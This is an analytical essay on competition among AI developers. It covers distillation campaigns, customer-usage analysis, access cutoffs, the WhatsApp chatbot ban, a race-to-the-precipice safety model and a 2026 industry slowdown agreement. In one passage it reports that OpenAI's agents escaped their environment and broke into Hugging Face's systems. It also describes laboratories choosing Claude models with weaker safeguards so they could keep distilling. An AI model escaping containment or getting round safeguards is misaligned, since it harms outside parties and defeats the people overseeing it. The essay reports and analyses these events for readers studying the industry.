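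Later counts were much larger. In June Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives new totals for five of them. The last column below shows each total divided by the number of days.

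| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

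Anthropic's descriptions of the traffic are better evidence of what a supplier can learn than these numbers are. Anthropic concluded that Alibaba was also using Claude to build training environments and to research model designs. It found that Zhipu's employees had given up on Claude Fable, whose safeguards degraded their results, and had switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

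Anthropic even learned about its rivals' customers. It reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude. An employee of one Chinese technology company, who thought the model was DeepSeek's, sent Anthropic the company's specifications and strategic objectives for a flagship AI programme this way. SenseTime, another of the seven, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers that saved them. A company that buys access through an intermediary therefore has to trust both the intermediary and the AI supplier.

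Anthropic was investigating fraud, and its stated safety reason was that distilled models can have dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. A start-up that pays under its own name is protected by a contract, and these accounts did not deserve that protection. But a developer could study the start-up more easily, because it already knows who the start-up is.

Anthropic has since automated more of this work. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data that distillers could harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting, and had turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. Its classifiers, programs that sort requests into types, wrongly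 flag fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. A customer that sends a million harmless requests could still have several hundred blocked. The classifiers run on Anthropic's main commercial models, so software now routinely examines requests to those models.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations on 8 September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. All of the companies except StepFun are also on Anthropic's September list.

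Some details of the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to help train the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the distillation continued after mid-2025 and the agencies' end date is wrong.

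China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November 2026. Anthropic and the three agencies, too, call distillation legitimate in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

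The disagreement is about distilling someone else's model on a large scale while hiding who is doing it. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". US export controls don't settle the question. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that they don't cover unauthorised distillation. However, developers' terms forbid customers from using the service to build competing models.

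Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind Anthropic's accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping cheap imitations of Claude. But its account is detailed, and other companies corroborated parts of the February findings, so large campaigns probably took place. How much the Chinese laboratories gained from them is less certain. EconoTimes notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

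The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommended that AI developers, cloud companies and resellers share information about suspicious activity, and that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Both measures could affect honest customers. A company that divides its requests among three suppliers shows each of them only part of its work, but the suppliers could see more of it if they compared records. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and might never find out why.

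### Reading every conversation

Until recently, the volume of text gave customers some privacy. At one minute each, reading the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would take about 1,260 people working full-time for a year. A small language model could read them all for about $30,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a price of ten cents per million tokens.

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this kind of work. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The software groups similar summaries, a model titles each group, and staff see only groups large enough to hide the individuals in them. They might learn that many people use Claude to repair websites, without opening anyone's conversation. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis, made with similar methods, of about a million API exchanges, mostly from businesses.

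Results like these help a supplier even if it never singles out a customer. If a tenth of its API traffic came from tax software, it would know that tax software might be worth making. Earlier platforms watched their rivals more directly. Facebook, for example, used its Onavo app to see which rival apps people were using.

An AI developer could do something similar by changing such a tool to group conversations by account. Without anyone reading a prompt, the summaries could then show which customers were building coding assistants, what each had added that month and what their users complained about. A promise that employees won't read customers' prompts is therefore too weak unless it also covers the information that software extracts from them.

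### What is documented and what is suspected

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers receive the prompts, code and documents that API customers send | Certain, since the model needs them to answer |
| Cloud companies obtained sensitive information about AI developers they had invested in | Documented in the companies' own files, often for only one partnership |
| A developer has analysed usage to identify competitors and their staff | Documented by Anthropic itself |
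| Chinese laboratories distilled American models on a very large scale | Alleged in detail by Anthropic and three US agencies; rejected by China's Commerce Ministry |
| A developer could have AI summarise each rival's usage for its product team | Technically possible, though a contract may forbid it |
| A developer has copied a customer's product by studying its prompts | Suspicion only; neither the FTC study nor the distillation disclosures show it |

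The last of these would be hard to prove even if it happened. When a developer launches a product that resembles a customer's, it may have got the idea from the customer's prompts, from overall usage statistics, or from trying the product, as anyone could.

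## How can an AI developer shut rivals out?

A developer that knows which of its customers are also competitors can treat them differently. The most direct way is to stop serving them. The developer can also ban certain uses by contract, set prices or limits that a competitor can't tolerate, keep the competitor out of a popular app, or buy it. Companies did some version of each in 2025 and 2026, usually for several reasons at once.

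### Three withdrawals of access

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers choose among several companies' models, and it recommended Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. In June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it had been selling to Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity.

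Other companies resold some access to Claude, but not enough to meet demand, so Windsurf stopped offering the Claude 3 models to its free and trial users. Those users could still use the models by paying Anthropic directly and connecting their own Anthropic account to Windsurf. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give users another good model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships, and it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The shortage explains why Anthropic might drop a customer but not why it chose Windsurf, and Kaplan confirmed that the main cause was the reports that OpenAI would buy the company. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Some weeks later, Windsurf's paying users regained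 direct access to Claude, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing and dangerous requests, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also breached Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code shortly before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

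Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, which it called standard industry practice, and much of what WIRED described sounds like benchmarking. Using Claude Code to help build a competing model is a clearer breach. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers. Losing access to Claude did little visible damage to OpenAI, which had its own models and released GPT-5 the same month.

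Cursor, another coding tool, had bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November, using a clause that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Its reasons were that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that, for safety, it had to be able to account for how customers used its forthcoming model, Astra.

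OpenAI accused Musk's other companies, not Cursor, of misconduct. The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) nevertheless finds OpenAI's concern reasonable, because Cursor handled a large stream of OpenAI's answers to programming problems, which its new owner could have used to train Grok. IDC also points to a commercial benefit for OpenAI, which sells its own coding tool, Codex, and would have removed a leading alternative to it.

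OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Truell had reason to make the loss look small, but Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, and users could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own keys. Truell also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

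When 12 November came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of shutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. If the new protections work, the companies were able to resolve OpenAI's stated worry by negotiating, which makes it more believable that the worry was real.

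| | Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Main stated reason | Reported takeover by OpenAI | Breach of terms | Distrust of the new owner, SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than a week | None made public | 76 days |
| Who stood to lose access | Free and trial users; number unknown | OpenAI's own staff | About 5% of traffic, by Cursor's count |
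| Alternatives | Own keys, Gemini | Its own models | Own keys; Anthropic's, Google's and SpaceX's models |
| What happened next | Direct access returned for paying users within weeks | Possible exception for testing | Supplier extended access, then signed a new contract |

Anthropic could have dropped Cursor too, for much the same reason it had given for dropping Windsurf. Instead, it expanded its support. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, written for Reuters, reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said hours after OpenAI's announcement that Anthropic would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Brown gave no reason, but State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), published on a marketing company's news site, suggests two. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so leaving would have lost Anthropic a lot of business,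 and Anthropic had been renting computing power from SpaceX since May. IDC also thinks the computing deal probably influenced the decision, which would mean that Cursor kept Claude partly because Anthropic needed something from Cursor's owner.

### Contracts that forbid competing products

Anthropic's commercial terms, which VentureBeat quotes, forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI and Google have narrower bans that cover only the training of competing models, according to State of AI.

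A ban on using a model's output for training is fairly easy to defend. A developer may spend billions of dollars on a model, and if any customer could copy much of its ability by distillation, the developer would have less reason to sell access. OpenAI says that even Musk's xAI has terms similar to the ones it broke. A ban on competing products goes further, because it also covers a company that trains nothing and sells a better program built around the model.

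What counts as competing also changes whenever the supplier launches a new product. A start-up that sells tax software built on Claude is an ordinary customer, but it becomes a competitor if Anthropic decides to sell tax software. Something like this happened to Cursor. According to *8/14*, mtslive's newsletter about the SpaceX deal, OpenAI's start-up fund led Cursor's first large investment round in 2023, and Cursor grew by reselling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models until both developers launched competing coding tools.

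Anthropic didn't enforce its ban against Cursor, and in 2025 Kaplan said that Anthropic didn't see Cursor as a competitor. A supplier that imposes a broad ban but tolerates most violations can choose whom to punish and when. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off xAI, whose engineers had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up their work. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that the models had stopped responding and that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy "for all its major competitors". Seven months later Anthropic's terms were the same, but the business relationship had changed. SpaceX owned both Cursor and xAI, and Anthropic was adding capacity.

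Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes Wu's prediction that the cutoff would cause "a hit on productivity" but also push xAI to develop its own coding product. Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX's AI division built together, came out in July. Outsiders can't say how much sooner it would have been released if xAI's engineers had kept Claude. Still, xAI lost a tool for making AI, which matters more than losing one for writing advertisements.

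Contract bans of this kind could make a long lead easier to keep. A developer whose AI could do AI research could refuse to sell the model to other AI laboratories and still earn revenue from banks, hospitals and car makers. It would have to detect laboratories that bought access under other names, and the Chinese distillation campaigns show how hard that is. But a laboratory that had to hide its use behind thousands of false accounts would struggle to build its daily research around the model.

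### Prices, limits and older models

A developer can worsen a competitor's access without cutting it off. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode and similar harnesses, which are programs that run a model through a long task, from using Claude through flat-rate subscriptions. OpenCode had been identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, which let its users run Claude on a subscription of up to $200 a month. Anthropic wanted such programs to use the API instead, which charges for every token. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

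An independent tool that buys Claude at API prices can't match the price of Claude Code's $200 subscription for heavy users, however good its software is. Economists call this a margin squeeze. It happens when a company that supplies its rivals also competes with them, and charges so much for the input, or so little for its own product, that an equally efficient rival would lose money.

But flat-rate plans often work because most subscribers use much less than the maximum. Suppose nine subscribers each use $100 worth of Claude a month at API prices and the tenth uses $1,000 worth. The average is $190, so a $200 subscription covers it. A harness that runs agents all night mostly attracts heavy users like the tenth, and the plan would lose money on them. To find out whether rivals face a squeeze, an investigator would need figures that only Anthropic has, showing whether Claude Code could still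 make a profit if it paid the same API prices as everyone else.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because the programs caused bugs it couldn't diagnose, which users then blamed on Claude. It also admitted that its filters had banned some accounts by mistake and said it was reversing those bans. OpenCode responded within days with a $200 plan that reportedly used a business API connection, and arranged with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions inside OpenCode. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave OpenAI, one of its largest competitors, a chance to win its customers.

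Ordinary pricing can also hurt a company that depends on its competitors' models. Palazzolo reports in *The Power of Defaults* that Cursor and similar businesses suffered because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their model prices steady instead of cutting them. That isn't suppression by itself, since a supplier has no duty to cut its prices. But Cursor reacted much as it might have to a hostile supplier. It built its own Composer models on open-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, partly to control its costs, according to Amplifying, which tracks AI companies. Cursor says the May 2026 version was more than 85% its own work. Anthropic had reason to notice, because Cursor reportedly supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue at one point.

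Withholding new models shuts a rival out more slowly than ending access. In August, OpenAI immediately stopped offering Cursor new models but left the older ones available until November, and Cursor seems to have gone without Astra until the December agreement. Because models go out of date within months, access to only the older ones becomes less and less useful. Rationing computing power can also weaken a rival without cutting it off. When computing power is short, every developer has to decide whose requests to serve first, and it can easily favour its own products. A rival that gets slow answers in a busy week can't tell whether the supplier is short of chips or is holding back capacity from competitors.

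### Control of the route to customers

In October 2025 Meta changed the rules of WhatsApp, its messaging service. Businesses use a WhatsApp API to exchange messages with their customers, and some AI developers had used it to offer general-purpose chatbots. From 15 January 2026, the new rules banned this where AI was the main service on offer, though a bank, for example, could still have a chatbot that answered questions about accounts. The law firm Steptoe notes that this left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only general-purpose one on WhatsApp.

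Meta said these chatbots overloaded a system it had designed for customer service. It also argued that people could reach AI assistants in many other ways, including app stores and search engines. The second argument has some force, since WhatsApp was only one of several useful ways for ChatGPT to reach customers. A small developer without a well-known app probably had more to lose.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025 and warned the company in February that it might order a temporary remedy. In March Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp but charged them for access, and a high enough fee would keep a small rival out just as a ban would. *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that the Commission rejected this arrangement in April.

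On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta must maintain that access until the investigation ends (Digital Watch, *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*). A company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

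According to EUbusiness, the Commission based the order on provisional findings that Meta appears to have been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and appears to have abused that position by shutting out competing assistants. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* adds that the Commission regards the change as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for others to use and had previously opened to them. The Commission says only that its findings hold "at first sight", so Meta could still win the case.

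The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta's announcement, which is fast for competition law but slow for AI. By then, rivals had been locked out for nearly seven weeks and had faced a fee for another three months. The Commission had used this power only once since 2003-era rules created it, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, according to the trade site PPC Land. A final decision will take much longer. The commissioner in charge hoped to reach one within three years (Ribera, 2026).

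Meta's power here came from messaging, not from having the best AI. A company can use its strength in a neighbouring market to shut out AI rivals, and even the frontier developer with the best model may be shut out this way. Owning a coding tool can give a company similar power. After buying Cursor, SpaceX could have dropped OpenAI's and Anthropic's models or moved them to the bottom of the menu to favour Grok, but it has said it will keep offering a variety of other companies' models.

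### Buying or hiring away a rival

Windsurf stopped being an independent company soon after it lost access to Claude. OpenAI's deal to buy it fell through, Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, which also makes AI coding software. It isn't known whether losing Claude helped cause the OpenAI deal to fail. Google may simply have wanted good engineers, as Microsoft may have when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff. But losing its leaders weakens a competitor whatever the motive, and a company that hires the people without buying the business can leave the customers and remaining staff to somebody else.

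SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was different because the buyer was trying to catch up. The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* reports that a SpaceX vice-president had admitted its AI division was "clearly behind" competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's computers for training its own models. A merger like this can increase competition by turning two weaker companies into one that can challenge the leaders. But it also ended Cursor's independence, and OpenAI gave that loss of independence as its reason for wanting to leave.

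Before that deal closed, xAI's lawyers told its staff to stop mixing with Cursor's, a few weeks after the two teams had begun working together, because antitrust rules require companies that plan to merge to behave as separate competitors until the purchase is complete. SpaceX had agreed to pay Cursor $10 billion if it didn't buy the company by the end of 2026. Few start-ups could negotiate such protection. A start-up that depends on its would-be buyer for its model is in a much weaker position, because the buyer can lower the price by threatening to cut off access.

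Hiring people doesn't guarantee that they will stay. All eleven of Musk's xAI co-founders had left by the time of the Cursor deal. A dominant developer that tried to hire every promising rival team would have to keep paying for new teams.

### What if there were only one supplier?

No developer was dominant during these disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors, and each was willing to withdraw its models from a company that a rival owned or might soon own. Kaplan's remark about selling Claude to OpenAI shows that competition was an explicit reason in at least one case. A developer doesn't need a monopoly to use access to its models against a competitor, and it would still have that option if it gained one.

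The companies that lost access survived mainly because they had alternatives. Windsurf could offer Gemini, and OpenAI could use its own models. Cursor had four suppliers and was building models of its own, and when one supplier announced that it was leaving, a competing supplier offered more capacity the same day. In a competitive market, a supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's business to a rival, which is probably one reason OpenAI resumed negotiations.

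With only one supplier of the best models, most of these alternatives would disappear or get worse. Users could bring their own key only as long as the supplier allowed it, since the key comes from the same company. Open-weight models would remain, but they might not save a tool marketed as having the best model. The dispute over Cursor put about 5% of Cursor's traffic at risk. If the departing supplier had carried 95%, 76 days would have been very little time to replace it, and the roughly five days that Windsurf got would have been almost none.

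Customers of a dominant developer would also have less to bargain with. Anthropic needed SpaceX's computers, and OpenAI could have cut off Anthropic in return. A dominant developer might still depend on others for chips and data centres, so the owners of those would keep some influence over it, but an ordinary start-up would have none. The law might not help the start-up quickly either. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

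A supplier could then do much of the harm without visibly cutting anyone off. Windsurf complained publicly that Anthropic's conduct would hurt the whole industry, and it could risk doing so because it had another model to sell. A start-up with only one possible supplier would be wise to keep quiet. It would also be wise not to build anything the supplier might want to sell, and its investors would probably tell it the same. If it complied, the supplier would have no need to cut it off, and a regulator would have no dispute to investigate.

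## When is holding rivals back a safety measure?

A developer that refuses to sell a dangerous model keeps it from both criminals and competitors. The refusal may protect the public, the developer's market position or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Some people who worry about AI accidents argue that the world would be safer with fewer developers. If they are right, some ways of holding rivals back would benefit everybody.

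### Why fewer competitors might take more care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into mathematical form. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

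A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and cutting corners helps a team little.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own choice alone,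 when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team expects to win less often. With four rivals, a team's own carelessness can hurt it only in the one race in five it expects to win, but it gains as much from cutting a corner as it would with one rival. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with high enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of 2.

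| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth just under 0.2 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The runner-up has no reason to overtake, and 0.4 is the highest safety level at which that is true. A leader with twice the lead could choose twice the safety level. In this version of the model, a developer far ahead of everyone else would take every precaution.

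More competitors can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Several of the model's assumptions favour a small field. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down and never improve its product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams have their own reasons to make AI safe in some respects, because it has to work in the real world. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, so nobody learns from a small accident before a large one, and that each team knows exactly how safe its own AI is.

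In the model, a working AI also counts as a full success whatever the winner does with it. Even if the winner used its AI to rule everyone else, the model's risk of disaster would not rise. Enmity measures how much the losers would mind, but it affects only their incentive to race. The model therefore can't show whether a lower risk of accidents would be worth a higher risk of abuse.

### What a lone developer would escape

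In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to take any risk. A real developer might still hurry, because it would have to repay investors and pay for computing contracts. It could also be very careful and still misjudge how safe its AI was. In a September 2026 blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

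Competitors catch some of one another's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI was comparing how Claude and its own models answered dangerous requests when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. If only one company had a model of that quality, nobody outside could make such a comparison. An employee who thought the company was being reckless would have no comparable lab to join. A government would also find it harder to order the company to withdraw an unsafe model if hospitals and banks had nothing to replace it with.

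Racing and monopoly create different dangers, and Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only the dangers of racing. It would be better to keep several developers and reduce the pressure on them to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing to depart from the equilibrium when a race becomes especially dangerous, though they also recommend mergers. A developer can also act alone by limiting who may use its AI system or what the system will do.

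### Claude Mythos Preview and limits on AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Everyone else had to wait, including small companies with software to defend and AI developers outside the programme.

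Outside evaluators found that the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. These findings support delaying wider release while defenders prepared, but they don't show whether Anthropic chose the right organisations to receive the model early.

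A limit on release doesn't by itself stop the developer from using the model. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview to write software and work on its next models while most of its competitors had no access. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, and the general restriction was short. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

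Amodei wanted the government to have a say in such decisions. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, portrayed political institutions as wise but slow. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the essay called for rigorous testing and auditing of frontier models, and for blocking or reversing the release of any that failed.

By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). When a government chooses the customers, a rival left out has less reason to blame the developer. But officials can have favourites too, and a developer may lobby them.

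Anthropic reportedly also left abilities useful for frontier AI research out of the models it released in November 2026. This limit would mainly affect rival developers and independent researchers, a narrower group than the Mythos restriction affected. It has a plausible safety reason, because if AI can improve itself quickly, having fewer laboratories with that ability would mean fewer places where the process could go wrong.

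That reason is much weaker if the developer keeps the full ability for its own research. The danger would continue inside the company, and its rivals would fall further behind, as in the earlier example of a leader that kept its automated researcher to itself. To find out whether a developer had done this, an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests what AI agents can do, would have to test both the version the developer sells and the version its own staff use.

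### The September 2026 agreement on pace

A slowdown that binds every leading developer avoids that problem, because none of them keeps a faster pace for itself. It would also give safety research more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing personally, makes the basic argument that safety work takes time and developers need enough time for it at each stage.

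In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's research institute, proposed a slowdown in which laboratories could check that their rivals had slowed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They warned that without such checks, the "least cautious" developers could catch up. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

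In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the threat from AI.

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei thought the Hugging Face incident could have been far worse.

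Anthropic would take one step without waiting for anyone else. It promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices and report incidents. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the rest of the plan. Leading laboratories would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, at one of four levels. From easiest to hardest, these were:

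- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of every model before release, perhaps run by a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

Amodei argued that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would cost a country little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

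The leaders of the other three companies agreed the same day. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the proposals. It all took nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman explained that pacing meant progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. In the press accounts, the leaders endorsed a direction but set no common speed, deadline or penalty for going too fast.

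They also had commercial interests. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a slower pace also hurts them. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Critics saw a bid for market position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast the technology could advance. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but his objection doesn't depend on the four companies having bad motives, since they could sincerely agree on rules that suit companies like theirs.

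Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on which developers it covers. Suppose the leaders are 12 months ahead of a fifth developer and agree to advance at half speed. If the fifth developer continues at full speed, it catches up in two years, so the agreement helps it. If a law also holds the fifth developer to half speed, it never catches up, and it needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the leaders' present level. Applying the same rule to everyone would therefore make the leaders' advantage last longer. A law could avoid this by exempting developers below the frontier until their models became dangerous.

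### The request for an antitrust waiver

American law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which could include a joint decision to improve products more slowly. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust action could deter even useful cooperation, such as testing models jointly or sharing information about risks. After Anthropic's June proposal, Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

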